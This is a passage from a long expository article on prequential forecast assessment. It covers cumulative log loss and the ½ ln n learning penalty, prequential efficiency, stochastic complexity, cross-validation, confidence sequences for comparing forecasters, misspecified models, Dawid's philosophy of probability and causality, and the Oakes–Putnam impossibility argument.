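The expression on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The approximation holds when θ̂ is close to θ. If θ̂ is the share of ones in i trials, the average value of (θ̂ − θ)² is θ(1 − θ)/i. The factors θ(1 − θ) cancel, and the expected extra loss on the next trial is about 1/(2i), whatever θ is. Adding this up over the trials gives

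½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) ≈ ½ ln n

The approximation is poor on the first few trials, but with a smoothed estimate the error changes the total excess loss by only a bounded amount. Grünwald and de Rooij prove this step for a broad family of one-parameter models. For a model with k parameters, the total excess loss is about (k/2) ln n under similar conditions. The best fixed probability in hindsight has a total loss about half a nat lower on average than the true probability, which does not affect the rate of growth.

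The formula ½ ln n works well even on small samples. For n = 8, it gives 1.04, close to the 1.03 above. With 60 ones in 80 trials, Laplace's rule loses 2.12 nats more than a constant forecast of 0.75. With 600 ones in 800 trials, it loses 3.26 nats more.

This explains the near tie with the fair coin. Forecasting 0.75 instead of 0.5 reduces the total loss on eight outcomes by 1.05 nats, but having to learn that probability adds 1.03. With 60 ones in 80 trials, the reduction is ten times as large but the added loss only doubles, so Laplace's rule finishes more than 8 nats ahead. If the share of ones had stayed near one half, there would have been nothing to gain from learning it, and the coin would have won by a slowly growing margin. An assessor who compares cumulative losses therefore doesn't need to add a separate penalty for complexity, because unnecessary parameters already worsen a model's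 early forecasts.

### Prequential efficiency

Dawid calls a forecasting system prequentially efficient for a model if, for any rival system, its cumulative log loss minus the rival's stays below some finite bound as the number of forecasts n grows. This must hold with probability one when the data come from the model, for almost every value of the parameter θ. The definition allows exceptions because a rival can happen to guess the true θ. If θ is exactly 0.75, a forecaster who says 0.75 every time beats Laplace's rule by about ½ ln n, which grows without limit, but the same forecaster does badly for every other θ.

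A Bayesian system whose prior gives positive density to every θ is prequentially efficient, as a betting argument shows. Suppose a gambler uses a rival's forecasts to bet against the Bayesian system. The logarithm of the gambler's capital equals the Bayesian system's loss minus the rival's. If the data came from the Bayesian system's own joint distribution, the capital would stay bounded with probability one, by Ville's inequality (the 1/c bound behind the betting test). Since that joint distribution is an average over θ, the capital must also stay bounded with probability one under almost every θ.

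A plug-in system is efficient if it uses a Fisher efficient estimator, which is one whose errors in large samples are as small as the model allows. *On efficient probability forecasting systems* (Skouras and Dawid, 1999) concentrates on plug-in systems and discusses how useful they are for checking and selecting models. A system that estimated θ from only every second trial would not be efficient. Its average squared error would double, and so would the total extra log loss from having to learn θ, from ½ ln n to ln n. The gap between this system and Laplace's rule would keep growing.

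The total losses of any two efficient systems for the same model differ by a bounded amount. The choice between them therefore matters little in a long record, because the extra loss from using a clearly worse model grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts. In a short record, the difference between the two systems can still affect which model scores better.

### Code lengths and stochastic complexity

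Log loss also measures how much a system can compress the data, because a code based on the system's forecasts can use about −log₂ p bits for a sequence the system gives probability p. In base 2, the total log loss is 7.98 bits for Laplace's rule and exactly 8 bits for the fair coin, one for each outcome.

According to *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010), Dawid and the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced plug-in systems independently, Dawid as forecasting strategies and Rissanen as codes. In Rissanen's approach, called minimum description length, the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. The stochastic complexity of the data, relative to a model, is the length of the shortest description obtainable with that model.

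Each possible sequence has a value of θ that gives it the highest probability. These maximised probabilities add up to more than one, so they must be normalised, by dividing each by their sum, to form a distribution. The stochastic complexity of a sequence is minus the logarithm of its normalised probability. For eight binary outcomes the sum is 4.25, so the stochastic complexity of the sequence in the table is 4.50 + ln 4.25, or 5.94 nats.

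This exceeds the hindsight loss by 1.45 nats for every sequence, and no code can guarantee a smaller excess. Laplace's rule did better here, with an excess of 1.03, but after eight ones in a row its excess would be ln 9, or 2.20. For large n, stochastic complexity and the cumulative loss of an efficient system both exceed the hindsight loss by about (k/2) ln n when the model is correct. (For plug-in systems the agreement can fail when the model is wrong.)

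Rissanen regarded the plug-in total as an approximation to stochastic complexity, not another definition of it. In a passage that Grünwald and de Rooij quote, he gave two reasons: the "inherent singularity" that can produce infinite losses, and the requirement that the data have an order.

### Comparison with cross-validation

Cross-validation is the more common way to compare models on data they were not fitted to. Its leave-one-out form forecasts each observation from all the others, while a prequential comparison forecasts each observation from only the earlier ones, then uses it as training data for later forecasts. Dawid describes both assessments as unbiased, but only the prequential one as uncorrelated.

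Leave-one-out and prequential evaluation also penalize parameters differently. With 600 ones in 800 trials, the loss of Laplace's rule exceeds the hindsight loss by 1.00 nats under leave-one-out and by 3.26 nats under prequential evaluation. The leave-one-out penalty stays near one nat per parameter as n grows, because every forecast uses nearly all the data. A useless parameter can fit noise well enough to offset a fixed penalty, so leave-one-out may keep choosing a model that is too complex even with unlimited data. The prequential penalty eventually prevents this because it grows with ln n.

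Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, found an exact link between the two. Leave-p-out cross-validation forecasts each of p left-out observations from the other n − p, then averages the log losses over those p observations and over every possible choice of them. If the order of the data does not affect their probability, the sum of these averages over p = 1, 2, …, n is minus the log marginal likelihood.

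The outcomes 1, 1, 0 under Laplace's rule illustrate this:

| Left out (p) | Used for training | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.924 |
| Total | | 2.485 |

The total is ln 12, and Laplace's rule gives this sequence probability 1/12. The identity holds because the cumulative loss is the same in every order and therefore equals its average over all orders. In a random order, the observation in position i is equally likely to be any of them, and the observations before it are a random set of i − 1 others. The average loss in that position is therefore a cross-validation score with i − 1 training observations.

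Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, expressed the same kind of identity using only leave-one-out scores, computed on all subsets of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) concludes that the marginal likelihood can measure out-of-sample performance. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, the marginal likelihood gives equal weight to every training-set size, including zero.

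### Does the order of the data matter?

Daily rainfall has a natural order, but a list of patients may not. If two analysts can get different total scores by putting the same patients in a different order, the comparison looks arbitrary.

For a Bayesian system that treats the observations as exchangeable, the cumulative log loss is the same in any order. Laplace's rule, for example, loses 5.53 nats on any arrangement of six ones and two zeros. With other systems or other losses, the total can depend on the order. The plug-in that waits for both a 1 and a 0 loses 5.12 nats in the original order, but 6.80 if the six ones come first. The same rearrangement lowers the total Brier score of Laplace's rule from 1.95 to 1.88. Fong and Holmes prove that, within a general class of Bayesian scores, only the log score always gives the same total in any order.

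Rissanen suggested using the order that gives the shortest code. This removes the ambiguity, but the order then depends partly on the outcomes being forecast. A safer remedy is to average the total over many random orders, although this requires refitting the system for each one. The order matters less in long records. If the model is correct and the data are in a typical order, the total for an efficient plug-in system stays within a bounded distance of the Bayesian total, which does not depend on the order. The NeurIPS tutorial abstract recommends prequential assessment even for data with no natural order, on the grounds that it avoids the indirect bias of cross-validation.

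### When early losses decide the result

The other common objection is that the early forecasts count too much. Before any data arrive, a Bayesian forecast depends entirely on the prior, and a very spread-out prior gives almost no probability to any particular outcome. In the cross-validation version of the total, a tenth of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the data.

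Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line with noise and compared three models: a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. With a prior variance of 1 for the slope and curvature, the line had the lowest cumulative loss, 156.3, against 158.8 for the constant. When they raised the prior variance to 10,000 on the same data, the line's loss rose to 160.8 because its early forecasts were vaguer, and the constant then had the lowest loss.

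Fong and Holmes suggest leaving the first forecasts out of the total. When the models trained on 10 percent of the data before scoring began, the straight-line model scored best under all three priors they tried. It is still hard to choose how much data to set aside. They offer some default values but say the choice depends on the situation.

Early losses can also matter when nothing is wrong with the prior. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, forecast the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. Their simpler model based each forecast on the previous character, and their richer model on the previous two. The richer model has many more probabilities to learn, so the simpler one forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The richer model forecast better after that, but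 it did not make up the difference in total loss until about character 310,000.

An assessor who chose the model with the lower total would therefore have used the worse forecaster for about 210,000 characters. A Bayesian average of the two models has the same problem. With equal prior weights, its total is never more than one bit above the lower of the two models' totals, but it gives more weight to the simpler model until those totals cross.

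The cumulative loss shows which system did better over the whole record, but it is a poor guide to which system to use next. Van Erven and colleagues address this by putting the prior on sequences of models. One such sequence uses the simpler model up to character 100,000 and the richer one after that. If the prior were spread evenly over 310,000 possible switching points, having to find the right one would add about 18 bits to the loss, far less than the 40,000 bits that switching would save.

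The resulting system is called the switch distribution. Like Bayesian selection, it eventually selects the true model under broad conditions if that model is on the list. In several standard problems where no model on the list is exactly true, it also learns at the best possible rate, which Bayesian selection can miss by a factor of ln n. The switch distribution is itself a forecasting system, so the assessor can compare it with the others in the usual way.

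### Is the difference more than chance?

A system can have a lower total loss than another because it was lucky. The betting test cannot show whether this happened, because it tests whether one forecaster's probabilities are right, not which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 10 percent each day, a forecaster says 1 percent, and a gambler bets as if it were 50 percent. If it rains on the first day, the gambler's £1 becomes £50. The forecaster's probability was wrong, but the gambler's was worse and would lose to it by about 0.22 nats a day in the long run.

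The economists Diebold and Mariano introduced the classic test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. The analyst takes the difference between the two losses on each trial, divides the average difference by its standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. The standard error has to allow for correlation between trials. According to *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, the main conditions are that the loss differences are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that their long-run average settles at its expected value. These conditions are doubtful when forecasters learn as they go.

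Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, dropped these conditions. Each trial has an expected difference between the two scores, given everything known just before the outcome. They estimate the average of these expected differences so far, which may change over time. Nobody can observe this average, but each observed difference equals the expected one plus an error that averages zero given the past. The running total of the errors, Sₜ, is therefore a martingale, whatever produced the forecasts and outcomes.

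The next step turns Sₜ into a gambler's capital. If the score differences always lie between −1 and 1, as they do for the Brier score, then for any fixed λ > 0 the quantity

exp(λSₜ − λ²t/2)

starts at 1 and never has an expected next value above its present one. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40. So with probability at least 97.5 percent, Sₜ stays below (ln 40)/λ + λt/2 on every trial. The same argument gives a lower limit. Dividing by t turns the two limits into an interval around the observed average difference, and the intervals for all t contain their targets together with probability at least 95 percent. Statisticians call this a confidence sequence. An assessor may look at it after every trial and stop at any time.

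These intervals are wide because they allow for the largest possible differences. The paper's main version uses the variation actually observed, which is usually much smaller when two forecasters tend to agree. Choe and Ramdas applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds. The betting odds had the lower Brier loss, by 0.0006 to 0.0027 per game. The simpler intervals would have had a margin of 0.017 on either side even with the best choice of λ, too wide to detect this difference.

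In simulations where the data source changed suddenly, the confidence sequences never missed their target, while a conventional 95 percent interval that the analyst checked continually missed its target at some point in far more than 5 percent of runs.

Log loss is harder to handle because it has no upper limit. Choe and Ramdas suggest either capping it, which makes it improper, or rescaling it so that it is bounded on one side. The rescaled score can show that one forecaster is worse than another, but it gives only a one-sided bound on the difference.

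The result also depends on what "better" means. Henzi and Ziegel's betting test tests the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every trial. The test can reject this hypothesis for a forecaster who is much better from Monday to Saturday but slightly worse on Sundays, although most people would still prefer that forecaster. Choe and Ramdas instead test average performance. When they compared two methods for forecasting rain in Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that one method had been better at some point between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average.

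With more than two forecasters, the assessor can keep a list of those that might still be the best. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for updating such a list after every trial, with a guarantee that covers all trials at once. In one simulation, a forecaster who gets steadily worse is the best on average up to trial 153, one with a constant bias leads until trial 549, and one who keeps improving leads after that. In a comparison of methods for forecasting wind gusts, some methods dropped off the list and later returned.

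A long record can still contain little information if the forecasts concern rare events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) considers intervals that should contain the outcome 99 percent of the time. The usual score is the interval's width plus, for a miss, 200 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the narrower one scores better by the difference in widths, which was known before the outcome. Only misses provide new information, so the effective sample size is the number of misses.

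The Diebold–Mariano test can therefore mislead in short records. Until a miss occurs, the narrower forecasts score better every day by a similar margin, so their advantage looks highly significant. Coelho also examined forecasts of extreme losses on seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, each expected to contain only about six losses beyond the forecast level. When the test found the less cautious model significantly better, the ranking was reversed on the remaining days in 18.4 percent of cases, compared with 6.9 percent when it found the more cautious model significantly better.

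## Can a model forecast well if it is wrong about how the data arise?

A forecaster needs only the distribution of the next outcome, and a model can get that nearly right while being badly wrong about the data-generating mechanism. This mechanism is the process, described by a joint probability distribution, that is supposed to produce the outcomes. Many statisticians hope to recover it, but the forecaster with the lower total loss may not have done so.

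An estimator is consistent in the classical sense if its estimates converge to the true parameter value as data accumulate. A forecasting system is prequentially consistent if its forecasts come to agree with those of the true distribution. For independent tosses of a coin, the two kinds of consistency coincide because the chance of heads is both the parameter and the correct forecast. When outcomes depend on one another, one kind can hold without the other.

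### A hundred readings from one scale

In an example from Dawid's slides, every outcome is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ. Repeated weighings of a packet on a faulty scale behave like this. Here μ is the packet's true weight minus the weight on its label. Each reading minus the label weight equals μ, plus an error shared by all readings from the scale, plus independent noise. The shared error has variance ρσ² and the noise has variance (1−ρ)σ².

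Someone who sees only this scale's readings can't separate the true weight from the shared error, because the average reading converges to their sum. The sample variance converges to (1−ρ)σ², since it measures only the noise. The maximum likelihood estimate of ρ is exactly 0 at every sample size, because readings that all share one shift look like independent readings with a different mean. So none of the three estimates converges to the true value.

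The forecasts do better. Take someone who knows μ, σ and ρ and has seen n readings with average x̄. This person is still unsure about the shared error and about the next reading's noise. For normal quantities, the reciprocals of variances add up as evidence accumulates, so the remaining variance of the shared error is

1 / [1/(ρσ²) + n/((1−ρ)σ²)] = ρ(1−ρ)σ² / (nρ + 1 − ρ)

Adding the variance of the next reading's noise gives the variance of the true forecast:

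(1−ρ)σ² [1 + ρ/(nρ + 1 − ρ)]

With no readings this equals σ², as it should. (Dawid's slides omit the factor ρ(1−ρ) from the second term, which makes the variance too large for small n but leaves the limit unchanged.) The mean of the true forecast is

x̄ + (1−ρ)(μ − x̄) / (nρ + 1 − ρ)

Suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, the correlation is 0.5, and 100 readings average 0.8. The table compares the true forecast for the next reading with two others. The last column shows how much each forecast's expected log loss exceeds the true forecast's.

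| Forecast for reading 101 | Mean | Variance | Expected extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Plug-in forecast from the three wrong estimates | 0.8 | about 0.5 | about 0.0001 |
| Forecast from the true mean and variance, ignoring the correlation | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

The forecaster in the last row has two of the three parameters exactly right but does far worse than the one who has all three wrong. As n grows, the plug-in forecast and the true forecast converge to each other, so the system is prequentially consistent even though its estimates are not consistent in the classical sense.

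### When Bayesian forecasts merge with the true ones

A Bayesian forecaster who gives positive prior weight to every distribution on a list will learn to forecast like the true one if it is on the list. Dawid's slides state this for any list whose members can be numbered. Suppose the candidates are two coins, equally likely at first, with probabilities of heads 1/2 and 3/4. After 6 heads in 8 tosses, the second coin has weight 0.74, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 0.685. After 60 heads in 80 tosses, the weight is 0.99997 and the forecast is 0.74999.

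Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem, mentioned earlier with Jeffreys's law, gives a general condition under which a forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones. Let Q be the true distribution and P the forecaster's. The condition is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, conditional on the first n outcomes. If the condition holds, dₙ tends to zero with Q-probability one. It always holds when P is a weighted average over a list of distributions that includes Q, because P then gives every event at least Q's prior weight times the event's true probability.

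Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem with bets. Suppose Ann always thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent and Ben always thinks it is 60 percent. They agree that Ann will pay Ben £9 after a wet day and Ben will pay Ann £11 after a dry one. Ann expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = £1 a day, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = £1 a day. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that their average gain will approach £1 a day. But one's gain is the other's loss, so each considers the result the other expects impossible. If their disagreement never shrinks, they therefore disagree about which outcomes are possible, which the theorem's condition excludes. The full proof covers forecasts that depend on the past and uses bets that are each settled before the next begins.

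Miller and Sanchirico conclude that the condition is much stronger than it sounds. Even a forecaster who considers all sequences of a given length equally likely is certain that the long-run frequency will be one half, because this amounts to treating the outcomes as tosses of a fair coin. If the true chance is 0.6, the long-run frequency is bound to be 0.6, which the forecaster considered impossible.

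Laplace's rule fails the condition too. A coin whose chance of heads is 0.65 is certain to have a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, but the rule's uniform prior gives that frequency probability zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two forecasters with continuous priors like this one, whose first forecasts for heads are 11 and 89 percent. After 600 tosses of such a coin, their forecasts for the next toss were about one percentage point apart and close to the true chance. But the distance dₙ between the two forecasters had fallen only to 0.23, and the distance between each of them and the truth was still 1 and will never fall.

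Prequential consistency concerns only the next outcome, so it can hold where full merging fails. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) studies a weaker requirement than full merging, that forecasts of the near future become close at nearly all times. It finds many cases that meet it without absolute continuity, including beliefs spread diffusely around the truth.

Nobody can observe merging directly, because the true forecasts are unknown. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves that various notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration, which depend only on forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster who passes all the relevant calibration checks therefore forecasts as well as one who has learned the truth.

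### Models that leave out the truth

These results require the true distribution to be on the list or at least compatible with the forecaster's prior. Otherwise, a wrong model can forecast badly forever. QuantEcon also describes a forecaster who believes that nature chose one of two distributions at the start, when nature in fact chooses between them afresh on every trial. Suppose the two are coins with a 20 and a 90 percent chance of heads, and nature picks each half the time. The true chance of heads is then 55 percent on every toss, 35 percentage points from either candidate. The forecaster comes to favour the 20 percent coin, because its average log loss is 0.11 nats lower, and keeps forecasting close to 20 percent however many tosses follow.

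A model with a continuous parameter can adapt more. For data from a distribution Q outside the model, Dawid's slides define the best parameter value after n trials as the θ that minimises

K(Q₁, P_θ,₁) + K(Q₂, P_θ,₂) + … + K(Qₙ, P_θ,ₙ)

Here Qᵢ is the true forecast for trial i, and P_θ,ᵢ is the forecast from the model with parameter θ. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from using the second forecast when the first is true. Dawid states that the difference between this best value and the maximum likelihood estimate tends to zero with probability one, whatever Q is.

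The model of independent trials with a constant chance of a 1 shows why. If the true chances are q₁, q₂ and so on, the best constant is their average, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the share of ones. The estimate minus the best constant is the average of xᵢ − qᵢ, where xᵢ is the outcome of trial i. This average tends to zero by Dawid's calibration theorem.

In the Markov chain discussed under calibration, the chance of a 1 is 0.9 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 0, and the estimate and the best constant both tend to 0.75. But in the long run, forecasting 0.75 every time gives an average loss about 0.17 nats per trial higher than forecasting the true probabilities. The definition also covers only past data. If the chance of rain is 20 percent for 500 days and 60 percent for the next 500, the best constant for the whole record is 40 percent, and the estimate will be close to it. That forecast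 was wrong every day, and it will be wrong tomorrow if the chance of rain stays at 60 percent.

The best value can also depend on which sequence occurs. Suppose a statistician models the scale's readings as independent with unknown mean θ. The best θ approaches the packet's weight plus that scale's error, so it might be near 0.8 on one scale and −0.3 on another. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, credit Skouras and Dawid (2000) with showing that an estimator's limit can be random when the model is wrong. Their examples include processes whose dependence fades too slowly, and non-ergodic ones, in which a single sequence, however long, may not reveal the averages over all possible sequences. This will trouble a statistician looking for one true value, but a forecaster needs only the value that suits the sequence at hand. Dawid and Tewari extend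 the idea from parameters to large classes of predictors.

### What learning costs when the model is wrong

When a one-parameter model is right, plug-in and Bayesian systems both lose about ½ ln n nats more than the best parameter value, because they have to learn it. Grünwald and de Rooij show that this agreement breaks down when the model is wrong. For independent outcomes from a single distribution P, and a broad family of one-parameter models, the plug-in system's expected extra loss is about

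½ × (variance of P / variance of the closest distribution in the model) × ln n

Under similar conditions the Bayesian system's extra loss is still about ½ ln n.

The ratio comes from the calculation behind ½ ln n. There, the variance of the data and the variance of the model were both θ(1 − θ), so they cancelled. When the model is wrong, the two variances can differ, so their ratio remains.

A Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose the counts have mean 4 but variance 12, so the ratio of actual variance to model variance is 3. Over 1,000 trials, having to learn the mean adds about 10.4 nats to the plug-in system's loss and about 3.5 to the Bayesian system's, apart from bounded terms. If every count is exactly 4, the ratio is zero and the plug-in system's extra loss stops growing after the first trial.

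The Bayesian forecast avoids the variance ratio because it averages many Poisson distributions, which makes it slightly wider than any single Poisson distribution with the same mean. The extra width helps if the data vary more than the model allows and hurts if they vary less, and in both cases it brings the total back to about ½ ln n. The problem doesn't arise for independent ones and zeros from a single distribution, because their mean determines their variance.

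The variance ratio can distort a comparison of models even when one of them is true. Grünwald and de Rooij consider Poisson and geometric models. A geometric distribution with mean 4 has variance 20. If the data are Poisson with mean 4, the plug-in loss from learning the mean is only 0.1 ln n for the false geometric model, but 0.5 ln n for the true Poisson model. If the data are geometric, this loss is 2.5 ln n for the false Poisson model. The comparison is therefore biased towards the geometric model in both cases. The false model's loss from having the wrong shape grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs this bias, but in Grünwald and de Rooij's experiments, plug-in comparisons took longer than Bayesian ones to stop making errors.

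A wrong model can also beat a right one because it has less to learn. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.52. Always forecasting 0.5 adds 0.0008 nats per toss to the expected loss. Laplace's rule allows for every possible chance and has to estimate the true one from the tosses. Its forecasts are better, on average, after about 600 tosses, but its total loss takes roughly 4,000 tosses to fall below that of the constant forecast. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, finds a similar effect in estimation. Estimates from a narrow model are more precise than estimates from the wider, true model when the truth lies within a "tolerance radius" of the narrow one. The extra parameter reduces bias but adds sampling error.

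### Does science need true probabilities?

In 2004 Dawid gave a philosophical defence of judging theories without assuming that any of them is true. He adopted de Finetti's focus on observable things and his view that probability is not observable. He also adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation and that passing a test never proves it. Popper strongly opposed de Finetti's account of induction, but Dawid thought the two had much the same view of how theories relate to the world.

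To combine the two, Dawid needed a way for data to refute a probabilistic theory. The theory that a coin is fair does not exclude any finite run of heads. His solution, which he traced to Jakob Bernoulli, Cournot and Borel, is to specify in advance an event to which the theory gives probability 1, and to reject the theory if the event does not occur. Calibration on an admissible selection is one such event. In the strictest version of this approach, only probabilities of 0 and 1 have a direct meaning in the world. A probability of 0.5 for a single toss is internal to the theory, and no observation can refute that probability in isolation.

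Dawid used the example of a mint to show the problem with treating such a probability as a physical fact. Suppose half of the mint's coins land heads 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent. If someone tosses the first coin repeatedly, the results might behave like independent trials with probability 0.7 of heads. If someone tosses every coin once, the results behave like independent trials with probability 0.5. The first toss of the first coin belongs to both sequences, so there is equal reason to call 0.7 or 0.5 its true probability. Dawid did not have to choose between them, because he tested each theory against a whole sequence.

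On this view, much of statistical inference needs reinterpreting, because it treats the statistician as learning about a true process that generates the data. Dawid would replace the assumption that such a process exists with the claim that some theory's forecasts agree with the outcomes.

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, reaches a similar position by asking why forecasts are useful. Suppose someone loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 3 units by going without one on a wet day, and nothing otherwise. Carrying it is then worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 25 percent. Suppose also that it rains on 4 of 40 days with a 10 percent forecast and on 18 of 60 days with a 30 percent forecast, so the rain frequencies match the forecasts. Someone who carries the umbrella only on the 30 percent days loses 42 units on the dry days among them and 12 on the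 wet days without it. The total of 54 equals the expected loss calculated from the forecasts, and it is lower than the loss from always carrying the umbrella (78) or never carrying it (66). The argument works even if the weather is fully determined and no real probabilities exist.

Many scientific questions are about what would happen if people changed something, whereas carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The statistician David Cox stressed this in 2001 in reply to Leo Breiman, who had argued that statisticians should rely less on models of how data arise and judge methods by their predictive accuracy. Cox pointed out that scientists often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in their data, and that such predictions are more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

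### Setting the barometer by hand

A record of good forecasts can leave open whether the model is right about how the data arise. In the calibration section, the forecaster with a barometer gives calibrated forecasts, with a 70 percent chance of rain on the half of days when the needle is low and 10 percent on the rest. If someone fixes the needle at "high", the forecaster will say 10 percent every day. It will still rain on 40 percent of days, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

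A rival theory, that the needle controls the weather, would have produced the same forecasts on every day of the original record. Under the weak prequential principle, the two theories therefore get the same assessment, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Their forecasts differ only for days when someone sets the needle.

Dawid responded by treating a causal theory as a more ambitious forecasting theory, one in which certain probabilities stay the same across several regimes, such as days when the needle moves freely and days when someone fixes it. In his example, a doctor makes some patients take aspirin for a headache, prevents others from taking it, and lets a third group choose. Under a simple causal theory, the durations of treated headaches have the same average and variation whether the patient or the doctor chose the treatment, and likewise for untreated headaches.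 Anyone with data from all three groups can test this by comparing frequencies.

The corresponding theory for the barometer fails because the chance of rain on a day with a high needle is 10 percent in one regime and 40 percent in the other. Dawid would next look for another variable that restores the agreement between the regimes. Air pressure does this, because once it is known, the chance of rain doesn't depend on who or what moved the needle.

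This answers part of Cox's objection. Dawid agreed that science looks for relationships that remain stable when conditions change, but he saw no need for new principles to test them. He acknowledged a remaining practical difficulty, which is that people often can't collect data under the regime that interests them. For example, nobody can run the same economy twice with different interest rates. A scientist then has to argue from knowledge of the mechanism, and a good forecasting record in the existing regime can't replace that argument.

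The two sides differ more over explanation. Suppose half of headaches last one hour and half last three, whether or not they are treated with aspirin. One theory is that aspirin does nothing, and another is that it shortens half of the headaches from three hours to one and lengthens the other half from one hour to three. Nobody can both take and not take aspirin for the same headache, so no data on durations with and without aspirin could separate these theories. Dawid called claims about such individual differences "fundamentally metaphysical" and wanted causal inference to do without them. A patient who wonders whether aspirin cured a particular headache may find that unsatisfying. A scientist who understood the drug's chemistry might say more, but on Dawid's terms only if the chemistry led to further predictions that someone could check.

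### Long horizons and new conditions

The faulty scale also shows that good one-step-ahead forecasts may imply little about the distant future. The plug-in model treats the readings as independent around 0.8. Its forecast for the average of the next 10,000 readings has a standard deviation of 0.007. The true forecast has a standard deviation of 0.071, because any mistake about the shared error affects every future reading in the same direction. Uncertainty about the shared error hardly matters for reading 101, where the noise is much larger, but it dominates once the noise averages out. An assessor interested in long-run averages therefore has to score forecasts of those averages.

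The plug-in forecasts fail more clearly if someone moves the packet to another scale with an independent error. The correct forecast for the first reading on the new scale has mean 0 and variance 1. The plug-in forecast, which still has mean 0.8 and variance 0.5, has an expected extra loss of 0.79 nats. The forecaster who knew the true mean and variance but ignored the correlation is now exactly right, after doing badly on the old scale. The 100 readings from the first scale could not have shown that the ranking would reverse.

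The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an extreme version of this problem. Call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Until that date, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same record of successes. Dawid wrote that a long enough test would distinguish the two theories, which "solves, or at any rate sidesteps" the riddle. But the test can distinguish them only after the date, when anyone who relied on the wrong theory has already made the mistake.

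An assessor can do better if the record already includes changes like the one to come. With readings from twenty scales, the assessor could score only the forecasts for the first reading on each new scale. A model that treats all readings as independent would have no particular disadvantage on the average of those scores, but it would learn too slowly from the second reading onwards. A model with a separate error for each scale could estimate how much scales differ and use that estimate to forecast the first reading on a twenty-first scale.

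## Can any forecaster succeed on every possible sequence?

A forecaster who doesn't know what conditions lie ahead might hope for a system that works in all of them. Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever happened, because an assessor can check calibration on many selections of days.

### Nature plays against the forecast

Oakes proved in less than a page that no coherent forecaster can do this. In the proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. If the forecast is x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is larger. For example, the chance of rain is 80 percent after a forecast of 30 percent, and 20 percent after a forecast of 80 percent.

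The days with a 30 percent forecast then behave like independent tosses of a coin that comes up "rain" 80 percent of the time. If there are infinitely many such days, it rains on 80 percent of them. The same argument works for any other forecast value, so the forecaster is miscalibrated. The forecaster's joint distribution determines each forecast from the past outcomes, so nature's rule depends only on those outcomes and is itself a joint distribution.

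In a simpler version without probabilities, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. An assessor separates the days with forecasts below 50 percent from the rest. It rains on every day in the first group and on none in the second. At least one group is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk and Shafer trace this argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, and refer readers to Dawid's comment on Oakes.

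Against Laplace's rule, this version of nature alternates dry and wet days, starting with a dry one. The first forecast is 1/2, so the day is dry. The next is 1/3, so it rains, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The forecasts continue 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2. The average forecast and the frequency of rain both tend to 1/2, so the rule looks accurate on average. But it rains on every day with a forecast below 1/2, and a forecaster who expected the alternation could have predicted every day correctly.

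Dawid's comment "The impossibility of inductive inference", printed with Oakes's proof, drew the wider conclusion that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction. Sterkenburg quotes these words in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

### No cleverest learning machine

Putnam's target was Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to reduce inductive reasoning to a formula that gives every prediction a degree of confirmation. Sterkenburg describes two requirements that Putnam thought such a formula should meet, and restates them roughly as follows:

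- If the outcomes follow a pattern that some computer program can generate, the formula should eventually give the correct next outcome a probability above one half, and keep doing so.
- A computer program should be able to calculate the formula's probabilities.

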